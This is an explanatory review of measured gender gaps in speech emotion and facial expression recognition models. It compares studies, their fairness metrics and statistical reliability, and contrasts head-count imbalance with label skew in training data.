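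The transformers' average gaps over all scales and corpora were between 0.007 and 0.029 in favour of women, and CNN14's was 0.043 in favour of men. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. For example, a large wav2vec 2.0 model with the smallest average gap among the transformers had valence gaps of +0.017 on MSP-Podcast, +0.032 on IEMOCAP and −0.045 on MOSI, a corpus rated for sentiment.

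To compare individual speakers, Wagner and colleagues used the 19 MSP-Podcast test speakers with more than 200 clips. They drew 200 clips from each speaker at random, computed the CCC, and averaged the result over 1,000 draws. The models' arousal and dominance scores were similar for most speakers, but every model had a low CCC for at least one speaker on each of arousal, dominance and valence. All the models did badly on the same two speakers for arousal and dominance, and the best transformer also did badly on one of them for valence.

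Wagner and colleagues ranked the speakers by how well each model scored on them, and the rankings were mostly similar across models. The rank correlation between any two models was at least 0.725 for arousal and 0.825 for dominance. For valence it fell as low as 0.333, so some speakers who were easy for one model were hard for another. Wagner and colleagues concluded that the transformers are fair between the sexes but not between individuals.

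Accuracy varies much more among individual speakers than between the sexes. On MSP-Podcast, the valence gap between the sexes was 4 to 16 percent of overall CCC, depending on the transformer. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.329 across speakers on the same corpus, which means that two speakers drawn at random differ on average by about two-thirds of the mean score. The two studies used different models and scores, so the comparison is rough.

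Wide variation in scores among speakers also makes a small gender gap hard to interpret. The MSP-Podcast test set that Wagner and colleagues used has 30 women and 30 men. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the average woman and the average man will vary by about ±0.05 from one group of this size to another, even if the model performs equally well for both sexes. Most of the valence gaps are within that range.

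In *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) estimated how large a gap between groups chance could produce. They simulated models that guess at random and so have no bias, compared their scores across groups 1,000 times, and used the largest difference as the threshold for real models. When the true labels differed a lot between groups, they first drew samples with similar labels from each group to remove the effect of unequal emotion mixes.

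All eleven models passed at least 88 percent of the fairness tests on every task, but those tests cover accents, languages and pitch as well as gender. The tests are also lenient. They allow each sex's score to differ from the score for the whole test set by up to 0.075 in unweighted average recall and up to 0.175 in recall of a single emotion. If women and men supply equal numbers of clips, the score for the whole set falls about midway between theirs, so a model could pass with a gap between the sexes of nearly 15 points in average recall, or 35 points on a single emotion.

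The axlstm model passed 98 percent of the fairness tests, the most of any model, but tied for the lowest average score on the emotion tasks. Weak models have less room for a gap, as with the filter banks in *Emo-bias*. Derington and colleagues warn that passing the tests does not prove a model fair.

Five of the six authors work at audEERING, a company that sells voice analysis software. The company's *What the voice reveals* (2026) describes similar tests of its product, devAIce. Scores for each gender differ from those for the whole test set by up to 0.06, and recall and precision for single categories or rating ranges differ by up to 0.1. By the same reasoning, the gaps between women and men could be about twice as large. The company does not report which gender scored higher.

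### Errors by emotion on CREMA-D

Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, fine-tuned HuBERT and WavLM on CREMA-D and studied the size of the errors instead of the number of correct labels. For each clip and each emotion, they computed the loss

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the clip carries that emotion and 0 if it does not, and p is the probability that the model assigns to it. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the right emotion and low probabilities to the others. It grows quickly when the model is confident and wrong.

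They then trained a second, much smaller model to predict this loss from the actor's sex, age group, race and ethnicity, together with 100 features from the emotion model's representation of the sound. They measured bias as the weight on sex in this second model. They coded men as +1 and women as −1, so a positive weight means larger errors on men.

| Emotion | HuBERT | WavLM | Larger errors on |
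|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +0.140 | +0.180 | men |
| Fear | +0.055 | +0.071 | men |
| Anger | −0.004 | −0.025 | women |
| Disgust | −0.027 | −0.023 | women |
| Neutral | −0.057 | −0.058 | women |
| Sadness | −0.068 | −0.073 | women |

For each of the six emotions, both models had larger errors on the same sex. Errors were larger on women for four emotions, but sex had by far its largest weight on happiness, where errors were larger on men. In both models, that weight was larger than the weight of age, race or ethnicity on any emotion.

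These weights are not accuracy gaps, because a model can have the same accuracy for both sexes but a higher loss for one if it is more confident when it is wrong. Ogunnubi and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they had deliberately made some groups' errors larger. The weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the strength of the link between group and error, compared with 0.59 for the gap in recall. The researchers give no margin of error for the CREMA-D weights. They also split the clips at random within each emotion, so the same actor could appear in both the training and test sets, which tends to make a model score higher than it would on new voices.

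In both *Emo-bias* and the study by Ogunnubi and colleagues, models did better on women's happiness in CREMA-D and on men's disgust and neutral speech. The studies disagree on sadness, where *Emo-bias* found an F1 about 8 points higher for women, while Ogunnubi and colleagues found larger errors on women.

Both results would follow if the models predicted sadness more readily for women. They would correctly identify more of the women's sad clips, which raises recall and can raise F1. They would also give a higher probability of sadness to women's clips that are not sad, which raises the loss. The labels may also matter. Lin and colleagues used listeners' votes, which can make the sadness label more common for one sex. Ogunnubi and colleagues describe the emotions as evenly balanced, which is consistent with labels based on the emotions the actors set out to portray.

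### Speech language models

D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition*, measured gender gaps in Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model, without training it on emotion themselves. They tested it on five corpora, including three acted ones with few speakers and MELD, which consists of scenes from the television series *Friends*. They compared women and men on parity (how often the model predicts each emotion), recall and accuracy. The parity and recall gaps are absolute differences averaged over emotions.

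| Corpus | Macro-F1 | Parity gap | Recall gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 76.6 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| IEMOCAP | 70.4 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| EmoV-DB | 69.6 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 37.0 |
| RAVDESS | 67.5 | 2.3 | 12.4 | 46.6 |
| MELD | 28.1 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 19.3 |

D'Asaro and colleagues emphasise the accuracy gaps, but the largest, 46.6 points, cannot be right as defined. Accuracy is the average of the recalls for each emotion, weighted by how common the emotion is. In RAVDESS, 12 women and 12 men perform the same sentences in the same emotions, so the weights are nearly identical for both sexes. The accuracy gap cannot be much larger than the average recall gap of 12.4 points, so the 46.6 figure must come from a different calculation or an error.

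The recall gaps, at 7 to 12 points, are more plausible, but they are averages of absolute differences, so they do not show which sex did better. Random variation also inflates such averages, and several of the corpora have few speakers. The MELD figures come from comparing three female characters with three male ones.

D'Asaro and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Macro-F1 fell as the temperature rose, especially above 0.7, while the parity and recall gaps hardly changed.

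A language model can also rate the strength of an emotion. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) compared such ratings of actors' recordings with the average ratings of human judges. The models rated both sexes as less intense than the judges did, but underestimated men by more. In the three most affected models, consistent underestimation made up 36 to 53 percent of the total error for men and 12 to 19 percent for women.

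The human ratings also differed between female and male actors. If the women performed with more intensity, the models exaggerated a true difference, but if the judges were biased, the models added to that bias.

### Results by study

The studies used different scores, so the sizes in the last column are not comparable from one study to another.

| Study | Model | Corpus | Who scored higher | By how much |
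|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 15 encoders | BIIC-Podcast | Women on happiness, men on neutral | 29 and 25 points of F1 |
| Lin and colleagues | 15 encoders | CREMA-D | Women | 2.5 points of macro-F1 |
| Lin and colleagues | 15 encoders | IEMOCAP | Women | 1.7 points of macro-F1 |
| Lin and colleagues | Leading encoders | MSP-Podcast | Depends on the encoder | About 1 point of macro-F1 either way |
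| Mitra and colleagues | Whisper encoder | MSP-Podcast | Men | 4.6 points in the share of speakers above 50% recall |
| Mitra and colleagues | Whisper encoder | In-house conversation | Men | 16.2 points in the share of speakers above 50% recall |
| Wagner and colleagues | Seven transformers | MSP-Podcast, valence | Women | 0.017 to 0.083 in CCC |
| Wagner and colleagues | CNN14 | MSP-Podcast, valence | Men | 0.080 in CCC |
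| Wagner and colleagues | Nearly all eight models | MSP-Podcast, arousal and dominance | Men | Slightly |
| Wagner and colleagues | Nearly all eight models | IEMOCAP, arousal and dominance | Women | Slightly |
| Ogunnubi and colleagues | HuBERT and WavLM | CREMA-D | Women on happiness and fear, men on the other four emotions | Weights of 0.004 to 0.180 on the loss |
| D'Asaro and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | Five corpora | Not reported | 7 to 12 points of recall |
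| audEERING | devAIce | Company test sets | Not reported | Up to 0.06 from the score for the whole test set |

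## Gaps measured in facial expression models

Gender gaps in facial expression recognition resemble those in speech emotion recognition. Overall scores for women and men usually differ by a few points. Gaps on single expressions are wider, and the gender they favour varies by expression. Fewer researchers have measured gaps in facial expression models than in speech models, and the main studies use small test sets or don't report which gender scored higher.

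### Early results on RAF-DB and CelebA

Before 2020, research on bias in expression models covered little beyond smile detection. Xu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, extended it to seven expressions. They used 14,388 photographs from RAF-DB, which has human labels for gender, race and age, and kept 2,876 for testing, 56 percent of which show women.

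Xu and colleagues trained three versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. The baseline receives only the photograph. The attribute-aware version also receives the person's gender, race and age. The disentangled version uses adversarial training to keep those attributes out of its internal representation. They trained each version with and without data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped, rotated, mirrored and contrast-adjusted copies of the photographs. The table gives unweighted average recall in percent, and the gap is the figure for women minus the figure for men.

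| Version | Augmentation | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 63.5 | 65.3 | −1.8 |
| Attribute-aware | No | 64.9 | 67.4 | −2.5 |
| Disentangled | No | 61.0 | 62.5 | −1.5 |
| Baseline | Yes | 74.1 | 72.3 | +1.8 |
| Attribute-aware | Yes | 74.1 | 73.7 | +0.4 |
| Disentangled | Yes | 74.4 | 74.2 | +0.2 |

All three versions did better on men without augmentation and better on women with it. Xu and colleagues measure fairness as the lower group's score divided by the higher group's, which doesn't show which group did better. The baseline's gap reversed but stayed about the same size, so its fairness score hardly changed (97.3 percent without augmentation, 97.6 percent with it).

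None of these gaps is clearly different from zero, since the 95 percent interval around each is about ±5 points. The test set has only 36 photographs of frightened women, 43 of frightened men and 45 of angry women, yet fear and anger each count for a seventh of the score. Domnich and Anbarjafari later cited this work as showing about 3 percent lower accuracy for women, which matches only the versions without augmentation.

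Gaps vary more in smaller groups. Among African American people, the baseline scored 15 points higher for men than for women without augmentation, but 21 points higher for women than for men with it. The test set has 204 photographs of African American people, including five of fear and six of disgust, and Xu and colleagues warn that results for such small groups are likely to be unstable.

They also trained the same versions on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, to decide whether a person is smiling. All six networks did better on women, scoring 93.4 to 93.6 percent for women and 91.2 to 91.9 percent for men. The gap of about 2 points is small, but the test set has 19,960 photographs, so chance probably doesn't explain it, even allowing for repeated photographs of the same people. Because accuracy is so high, the gap is also noticeable relative to the error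 rate. With smiling and non-smiling faces weighted equally, the baseline without augmentation made errors on 6.5 percent of women's photographs and 8.2 percent of men's.

*Balancing the Scales* (2024) tests a debiasing method for smile detection on CelebA. It reports a gender fairness score of 99.1, against 98.3 for the method of Xu and colleagues, so little gap remains on this task. The results don't cover anger, fear or sadness, where models make far more mistakes.

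### Six video networks trained on men, women or both

Domnich and Anbarjafari used SASE-FE, a set of videos in which 32 men and 18 women each display six emotions, once genuinely and once faked. They set aside five men and five women for testing. They merged contempt, disgust and anger into one class, "upset", because the three are hard to tell apart. This left four classes.

Domnich and Anbarjafari trained six networks three times each, on everyone, on men only and on women only, which produced 18 models. Four of the networks, VGG16, VGGFace, ResNet50 and SENet, extract features from single frames and pass them to a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which processes them in frame order. VGG16 and VGGFace share a design, but VGG16 was pre-trained on general images and VGGFace on faces. The other two networks, 3D-CNN and ResNet3D, apply filters across time as well as across the image.

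They concluded that networks trained on both men and women recognise surprise better in men, sadness and upset better in women, and happiness about equally well in both. They based this on per-emotion accuracy, which also counts clips correctly labelled as not showing the emotion, such as "not upset". Their appendix also lists recall, which leads to a different conclusion for two of the four emotions. The table shows recall in percent, averaged over the six networks, with women's scores first. The appendix tables for single-sex training have the wrong captions, but their order and values show which is which.

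| Emotion | Trained on everyone | Trained on men | Trained on women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 58 / 65 | 48 / 72 | 25 / 50 |
| Upset | 72 / 82 | 62 / 75 | 68 / 78 |
| Sadness | 67 / 37 | 28 / 25 | 47 / 22 |
| Happiness | 90 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 87 / 57 |
| Average | 72 / 63 | 57 / 60 | 57 / 52 |

Recall for upset was higher for men, although accuracy was higher for women. The networks trained on everyone labelled 31 percent of men's non-upset clips as upset, compared with 14 percent of women's. Applying the label to men more often raised their recall, but the false positives lowered their accuracy. Accuracy for happiness looked equal, but recall was 20 points higher for women.

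For each emotion, the recall gap favored the same sex whether the networks were trained on men or on women, though the gap for sadness was small in those trained on men. This suggests that the gaps depend partly on the test clips, not only on who was in the training set. However, all 18 models were tested on the same ten people, with 10 scored clips per class for each sex, so the pattern could be specific to those people.

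Training on one sex did not always help recognition of that sex. Networks trained on women recognized surprise in only 25 percent of the clips of surprised women, while networks trained on men recognized it in 48 percent. Domnich and Anbarjafari infer that the women available for training displayed surprise weakly. There were also only 13 women available for training, compared with 27 men.

On average over the four classes, networks trained on a single sex did slightly better on that sex than on the other, by 3 points for men and 5 for women. Domnich and Anbarjafari's tables contradict their statement that the networks trained on women did better on men overall, a result they call unexpected. Networks trained on both sexes had the highest average recall for men and for women but the widest average gap, 8 points in favour of women, even though about two-thirds of the people available for training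 were men.

#### An unstable ranking of architectures

Domnich and Anbarjafari ranked the networks on equalized odds, equal opportunity and the accuracy difference that they call demographic parity, partly to find out which architectures are biased. SENet with its LSTM layer was the fairest network on all three measures when they trained on men only, and the most biased on all three when they trained on women only.

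The other networks also changed places. This table shows the gap in average recall, women minus men, in points.

| Network | Trained on everyone | Trained on men | Trained on women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-CNN | +15.0 | +5.0 | −2.5 |
| ResNet3D | +2.5 | −7.5 | +7.5 |
| ResNet50 | +10.0 | −12.5 | +7.5 |
| SENet | +12.5 | +2.5 | +12.5 |
| VGG16 | −7.5 | −10.0 | −5.0 |
| VGGFace | +17.5 | +2.5 | +10.0 |

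3D-CNN had the second-largest gender gap when trained on everyone and the smallest when trained only on women. VGG16 was the only model that did better on men in all three cases.

These rankings are based on only 40 scored clips per sex, so one clip changes average recall by 2.5 points. SENet's gaps of 2.5 and 12.5 points differ by only four clips. The 95 percent interval around a single network's gap is about ±20 points, wider than any gap in the table.

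The equal-opportunity ranking also hides gaps on individual emotions, because it follows the gap in average recall, where opposite gaps cancel out. ResNet3D trained on everyone ranked as the least biased network by this measure, with a gap of 2.5 points. Yet its recall was 30 points higher for men on both surprise and upset, 40 points higher for women on sadness, and 30 points higher for women on happiness. SENet trained on men also had a 2.5-point gap, but it recognized all the happy women and only 60 percent of the happy men.

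### Seven networks on four photograph datasets

Hosseini and colleagues used far more data, merging AffectNet, ExpW, FER2013 and RAF-DB into 404,755 training images and 22,858 validation images. They tested MobileNet, ResNet, XceptionNet, ViT and CLIP, as well as two networks designed for facial expressions, POSTER and CEPrompt. POSTER uses self-attention, and CEPrompt guides a vision transformer with prompts that describe the context.

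The gender score is the average of four gaps, one each for equalized odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and treatment equality. Treatment equality compares the groups' ratios of missed faces to false alarms. Each gap is the largest found for any single expression. The combined score averages the gender score with similar scores for age and race. Lower scores mean smaller gaps.

The table also shows two simpler figures from the same tests. Average recall is the mean over the seven expressions, and the last column is the mean absolute gap between women's and men's recall over those expressions.

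| Network | Average recall (%) | Combined score | Gender score | Mean recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 54.7 | 14.6 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 5.4 |
| CEPrompt | 61.7 | 15.4 | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| POSTER | 62.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 6.7 |
| MobileNet | 57.3 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 5.1 |
| CLIP | 47.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| ViT | 59.2 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 7.3 |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that ResNet and XceptionNet, the convolutional networks with residual (shortcut) connections, have the least bias and that ViT and CLIP have the most. They base this on the combined score, which includes race, the attribute with the largest gaps. On gender alone, ResNet still has the lowest score and ViT and CLIP the highest, but CEPrompt scores lower than XceptionNet.

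Treatment equality accounts for most of the differences in the gender score. It ranges from 16.0 for ResNet to 34.8 for ViT, while the other three measures vary much less between networks. Without it, all seven gender scores would fall between 11.7 and 13.8. Treatment equality uses the ratio of misses to false alarms, which is sensitive to small changes when false alarms are rare. If a model misses 40 percent of angry faces in both sexes and wrongly labels 2 percent of women's other faces and 3 percent of men's as angry, the ratios are 20 and 13, although the false alarm rates differ by only one percentage point.

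The mean recall gap is easier to interpret and differs more clearly by architecture. It is 4.3 to 5.4 points for the three convolutional networks and 6.7 to 7.5 points for the four that use attention. This difference could also come from training, because Hosseini and colleagues trained the convolutional networks and ViT in full for 30 epochs (passes through the data) but only fine-tuned CLIP, POSTER and CEPrompt, for 5 epochs.

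Differences in overall accuracy do not explain the models' ranking by gap size. ResNet had the smallest gaps and the second-lowest average recall, but CLIP had the lowest recall and some of the largest gaps.

#### Which expressions have the largest gaps

The recall gap, averaged over the seven networks, was about 10 points for both anger and happiness, 5 to 6 for surprise, fear and disgust, and under 3 for sadness and neutral faces. The networks differed most on anger, where the gap ranged from 4.6 points for MobileNet to 15.4 for CLIP.

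The gaps on happiness are the most reliable because the datasets contain so many happy faces. If the validation images have the same mix of expressions and genders as the four datasets together, the 95 percent interval for the gap is about ±1.5 points for happiness, ±6 for anger and ±8.5 for disgust. The recall gap on happiness was at least 6.8 points in every network. The gaps on disgust ranged from 2.2 to 9.0 points, and most of them could be due to chance. The gender score keeps only the largest of seven gaps, which favours the expressions with the noisiest estimates.

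Hosseini and colleagues report only the size of each gap, so their results do not show whether women's or men's happiness is easier to recognise. Errors in the DeepFace gender tags could also account for part of the gap.

The equalized odds figures are harder to interpret. ViT's recall for sadness differed by 7.1 points between the sexes, but its equalized odds score for sadness was only 0.5. A measure of equalized odds violations should not be much smaller than the recall gap, so the published score must combine the errors in a way that reduces the gap's effect.

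Demographic parity gaps were widest for happiness, at 13.7 to 16.1 points. These gaps mostly reflect the labels. Across the four datasets, about 53 percent of the women's photographs and 35 percent of the men's are labeled "happy", so even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 18 points on images with that mix.

### Vision-language models

In the first version of their paper, Hosseini and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images and text. They did not train it, but prompted it with each photograph and a list of the seven expressions, asked for a one-word answer, and told it to choose at random if it could not decide.

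GPT-4o-mini had the highest gender score of the six, 21.4, and the highest combined score, 19.1, just above ViT's 19.0. Its results on the four measures pointed in different directions:

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini, gender | Other five models, gender |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 9.7 | 11.0 to 13.4 |
| Demographic parity | 12.8 | 13.9 to 16.1 |
| Equal opportunity | 17.9 | 9.5 to 15.4 |
| Treatment equality | 45.3 | 16.0 to 34.8 |

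The model had the smallest gender gaps on two measures and the largest on the other two. Its high overall score comes mainly from treatment equality. Its recall gaps were also wide, averaging 9.7 points over the seven expressions and reaching 17.9 for anger and 14.9 for disgust. The instruction to guess may have contributed, because random answers would have lowered recall more for whichever sex had more photographs that the model could not classify.

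The latest version leaves out GPT-4o-mini and adds POSTER and CEPrompt. The scores of the five models that appear in both versions are unchanged, so the finding that ViT and CLIP have the largest gaps does not come from new measurements of those two models.

The dataset ratings did change. The first version rated the datasets by their number of images and how evenly those were spread over groups, and found AffectNet the least biased and ExpW the most. The latest version uses seven other statistics and rates AffectNet the most biased (30.4) and FER2013 the least (27.9). On gender alone, the four datasets score between 23.2 and 24.6, so the new statistics hardly separate them.

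GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer benchmarks of facial expression recognition cover some of the much stronger models that have replaced it. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compares 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and sets the temperature to zero to reduce random variation in the answers. That removes one difficulty with the GPT-4o-mini test, where the prompt asked for random choices.

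*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) tests six models, including GPT-5-mini, on written image captions. It changes only the gender of the person in each caption and checks whether the model assigns each emotion equally often to men and women. This demographic parity test avoids a problem with photograph datasets, where expression, pose and lighting can differ along with gender. Captions contain no faces, however, so the test measures how a model responds to gender in text and cannot show whether it reads women's and men's faces equally well.

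## Two kinds of imbalance in the training data

Researchers often blame gender gaps on unbalanced training data, which can refer to two different problems. In head-count imbalance, also called representational bias, one sex supplies more of the training samples than the other. In label skew, also called stereotypical bias, an emotion makes up a larger share of one sex's samples than of the other's.

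A dataset can have either problem without the other, as in these two invented training sets:

| Training set | Angry women | Sad women | Angry men | Sad men | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 900 | 900 | Head-count imbalance |
| B | 200 | 800 | 800 | 200 | Label skew |

In set A, men supply nine-tenths of the samples, but anger makes up half of the samples from each sex. In set B, women and men supply 1,000 samples each, but anger makes up a fifth of the women's samples and four-fifths of the men's.

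Laboratory datasets often resemble set A, because each person performs every emotion. The SASE-FE videos used by Domnich and Anbarjafari show 32 men and 18 women, but all of them display the same six emotions. Photographs collected from the web tend to resemble set B. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024), in *Less can be more*, tagged the 282,853 training images of AffectNet with FairFace, a program that estimates gender from a photograph and has a reported accuracy of 92 to 98 percent. Women and men supply almost equal numbers of images but different mixes of expressions:

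| Expression | Images of women | Images of men | Share of women's images | Share of men's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 79,797 | 54,241 | 55.8% | 38.8% |
| Neutral | 33,708 | 40,858 | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Sad | 11,175 | 14,156 | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| Angry | 6,962 | 17,803 | 4.9% | 12.7% |
| Surprised | 6,439 | 7,588 | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Afraid | 3,117 | 3,222 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Disgusted | 1,733 | 2,054 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
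| All | 142,931 | 139,922 | 100% | 100% |

Cramér's V measures label skew, the association between sex and expression. For a dataset with two sexes, V = √(χ²/n), where n is the number of images and χ² measures how far the counts for each combination of sex and expression depart from those expected if the two were unrelated. V is 0 if both sexes have the same mix of expressions and 1 if the expression always reveals the sex. AffectNet has a V of 0.19.

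V gives little weight to skew in rare emotions. In an otherwise balanced version of AffectNet, removing every image of a happy woman gives a V of 0.56. Removing every image of an angry woman gives only about 0.24, because anger makes up 6 percent of the images. A dataset can therefore have a fairly low V even when one emotion is severely skewed.

### How each kind could produce a gap

A classifier that makes as few errors as possible would estimate the probability of an emotion from two quantities:

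P(emotion | clip, sex) ∝ P(clip | emotion, sex) × P(emotion | sex)

P(clip | emotion, sex) is how likely a person of that sex is to sound or look like the clip when they feel the emotion. P(emotion | sex) is how common the emotion is among that sex's samples.

An imbalance in the number of women and men changes neither quantity, but it leaves the network with fewer examples of how one sex expresses each emotion. This matters if women and men express an emotion differently and the smaller group supplies too few examples to learn from, in which case more data from that group would help. If they express it the same way, a network trained mostly on men should also work for women.

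Label skew makes P(emotion | sex) differ between men and women in the training data, so a person's sex becomes evidence about their emotion. The network can use this evidence without a gender tag because voices and faces usually reveal sex. More data with the same skew would not help, since the network would learn the same association more precisely.

### An example with equal numbers of men and women

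Set B shows how label skew alone can produce a gap. Suppose that half the angry clips and half the sad clips are easy to identify, and the rest sound the same whichever emotion they carry.

The men have 500 ambiguous clips, of which 400 are angry and 100 are sad. A classifier that labels them all angry gets 400 right. The women's ambiguous clips are the reverse, 100 angry and 400 sad, so it should label them all sad. The best classifier therefore uses sex to break ties, with these results:

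| Measure | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for anger | 50% | 100% | −50 |
| Recall for sadness | 100% | 50% | +50 |
| Average recall | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Share of clips that are angry | 20% | 80% | −60 |
| Share of clips labelled angry | 10% | 90% | −80 |

The classifier detects anger in all of the men's angry clips but only half of the women's, although women and men supply equal numbers of clips and express anger equally clearly. Accuracy and average recall are the same for both sexes, so neither reveals the problem. The classifier also exaggerates the skew, labeling 90 percent of the men's clips angry when only 80 percent are.

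Ignoring sex would reduce accuracy from 90 to 75 percent, so training on this data favors a classifier that uses it. If women and men are angry equally often in the population where the classifier is used, its accuracy falls to 75 percent, no better than that of a classifier that ignores sex, but the 50-point gaps in recall remain.

Real clips are ambiguous to different degrees. Suppose the strength of the evidence for anger follows one bell curve for angry clips and another for sad clips, the curves overlap and have equal width, and a classifier that ignores sex gets 75 percent of clips right. If anger outnumbers sadness 4 to 1 among men and sadness outnumbers anger 4 to 1 among women, the best classifier that uses sex has a recall for anger 59 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap shrinks to 19 points when the ratios are 3 to 2 and to about 5 points when they are 11 to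 10. In theory, then, any skew produces a gap, but a small skew produces only a small one.

In this model, the classifier's cut-off moves in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, so going from 10:1 to 20:1 moves it as far as going from 1:1 to 2:1.

### Head counts and gaps in speech corpora

BIIC-Podcast had the largest gender gaps in *Emo-bias* despite apparently similar numbers of male and female clips. *Is It Still Fair?* lists 9,654 male and 9,326 female clips in the part of the corpus that it uses. (The two numbers add up to 274 more than the total it gives.)

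This comparison is imperfect because the counts cover only four emotions, while Lin and colleagues trained on eight. Wu and colleagues report 48,815 training clips in the full release, where the split between women and men may differ.

*Is It Still Fair?* also reports a more direct comparison, using models trained on almost equal numbers of male and female English clips from MSP-Podcast and then transferred to the Mandarin clips of BIIC-Podcast. A separate classifier for each emotion decides whether it is present. The table shows the gender gap in unweighted average recall for anger, averaged over ten runs, for three transfer methods.

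| Transfer method | Gap on MSP-Podcast | Gap on BIIC-Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning, which adapts the model with a few target clips | −3.3 | +12.7 |
| Adversarial training | +0.8 | −15.9 |
| Phonetic anchoring, which aligns the languages through shared speech sounds | +2.9 | +13.8 |

Near-equal numbers of men and women did not prevent gaps of 13 to 16 points on the Mandarin clips. Head counts alone also cannot explain why the sex with the higher score changed with the transfer method, since the clips were the same.

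Mitra and colleagues, whose models did better on men, write that their male-heavy training set "likely contributes" to the gap, but they did not test this by training on equal numbers of women and men. Results from *Emo-bias* make the explanation less certain. Its models were also trained on MSP-Podcast, in which most identified speakers are men, yet some models scored about a point higher for women.

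The balance of male and female speech in the training data has a clearer effect on another voice task, detecting synthetic speech. In *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), detectors trained mostly on one sex did worse on the other in 31 of 32 types of attack. Adding more male speech to a female training set reduced the gap in error rate from 1.9 to 0.4 percentage points. Emotion recognition may be different, because the sexes can also differ in how often each emotion appears in the training data.

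### Removing women or men from face datasets

A better test changes only the balance of a dataset. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022), in *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, did this with FER+, a version of the FER2013 photographs with corrected labels. Women appear in 50.1 percent of its images but only 36 percent of the angry ones, and men appear in only 39 percent of the happy ones.

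They first made a balanced version with equal numbers of women and men for each expression. They then removed women or men from the angry images in steps of 20 percent until none were left, and did the same with the happy images. They also trimmed the other expressions so that each kept its share of the dataset. For every version, they trained ten copies of VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, from scratch and tested them on the unaltered FER+ test images. The table gives recall in percent for the altered expression. Each training set in the table has about 9,475 images.

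| Expression tested | Training set | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Balanced | 73.2 | 76.3 | −3.1 |
| Anger | No angry women | 51.9 | 81.3 | −29.4 |
| Anger | No angry men | 76.0 | 55.9 | +20.2 |
| Happiness | Balanced | 87.8 | 87.7 | +0.1 |
| Happiness | No happy women | 78.0 | 89.1 | −11.1 |
| Happiness | No happy men | 87.9 | 72.9 | +15.0 |

The gaps arise mainly because recall for the missing sex fell by 10 to 21 points, while recall for the other sex rose by at most 5 points. Networks trained on no angry women still recognised about half of the angry women in the test, so they could apply much of what they had learned from men.

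The gap for disgust ranged from 8 to 24 points in favour of men, although Dominguez-Catena and colleagues never altered the training data for that expression. They call this result unreliable because FER+ has so few disgusted faces. The published averages are consistent with the test set having 16 disgusted men and 15 disgusted women. Averaging over ten networks reduces the variation from training but cannot make up for so few test faces.

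#### A range with no visible harm

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that the gap stayed close to its level with balanced data when they removed up to 20 percent of one sex's images for anger, and up to 40 percent for happiness. They call this range a safe zone, but warn that it depends on the expression.

FER+ has a shortage of angry women equivalent to removing about 43 percent of them from a balanced set, and a shortage of happy men equivalent to removing about 37 percent. By the paper's limits, the skew in anger is large enough to cause a gap, but the skew in happiness is just within the safe range.

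The later experiment in *Less can be more*, which used AffectNet, found that even small amounts of skew affected the networks. Its training sets had 117,375 images, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset might make the effect stronger, though they have not confirmed this. The experiment also used a different, pre-trained network.

The effect may also be present in both experiments but hard to see in the smaller one. In the bell-curve example, small skews produce gaps of only a few points. The gap for anger in FER+ had a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points across training runs, even with the same amount of skew. Averaging ten runs removes most of this variation, but an effect of 2 or 3 points could still be missed.

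#### Head count against label skew

*Less can be more* compares the two kinds of imbalance directly. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues started from a balanced set of 117,375 images of women and 117,375 of men, and drew training sets half the size of the full set. In 11 of them, the share of women was the same for every expression and ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. In another 77, they varied the share of women in one expression at a time and kept the other six balanced. They trained a ResNet50, pre-trained on general images, three times for each setting and measured recall on the 3,488 AffectNet test images.

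| Training set | Recall measured for | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No women at all | Average of seven expressions | −6 |
| No men at all | Average of seven expressions | +7 |
| No women at all | Anger | −24 |
| No angry women | Anger | −44 |
| No angry men | Anger | +47 |
| No neutral women | Neutral | −69 |
| No neutral men | Neutral | +76 |

Removing one sex from the training data had a surprisingly small effect. Only anger showed a large gap, and only when the training set had no women. Removing men barely changed how well the networks recognised men's anger. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues suggest that women and men may express emotions differently, but they did not test this.

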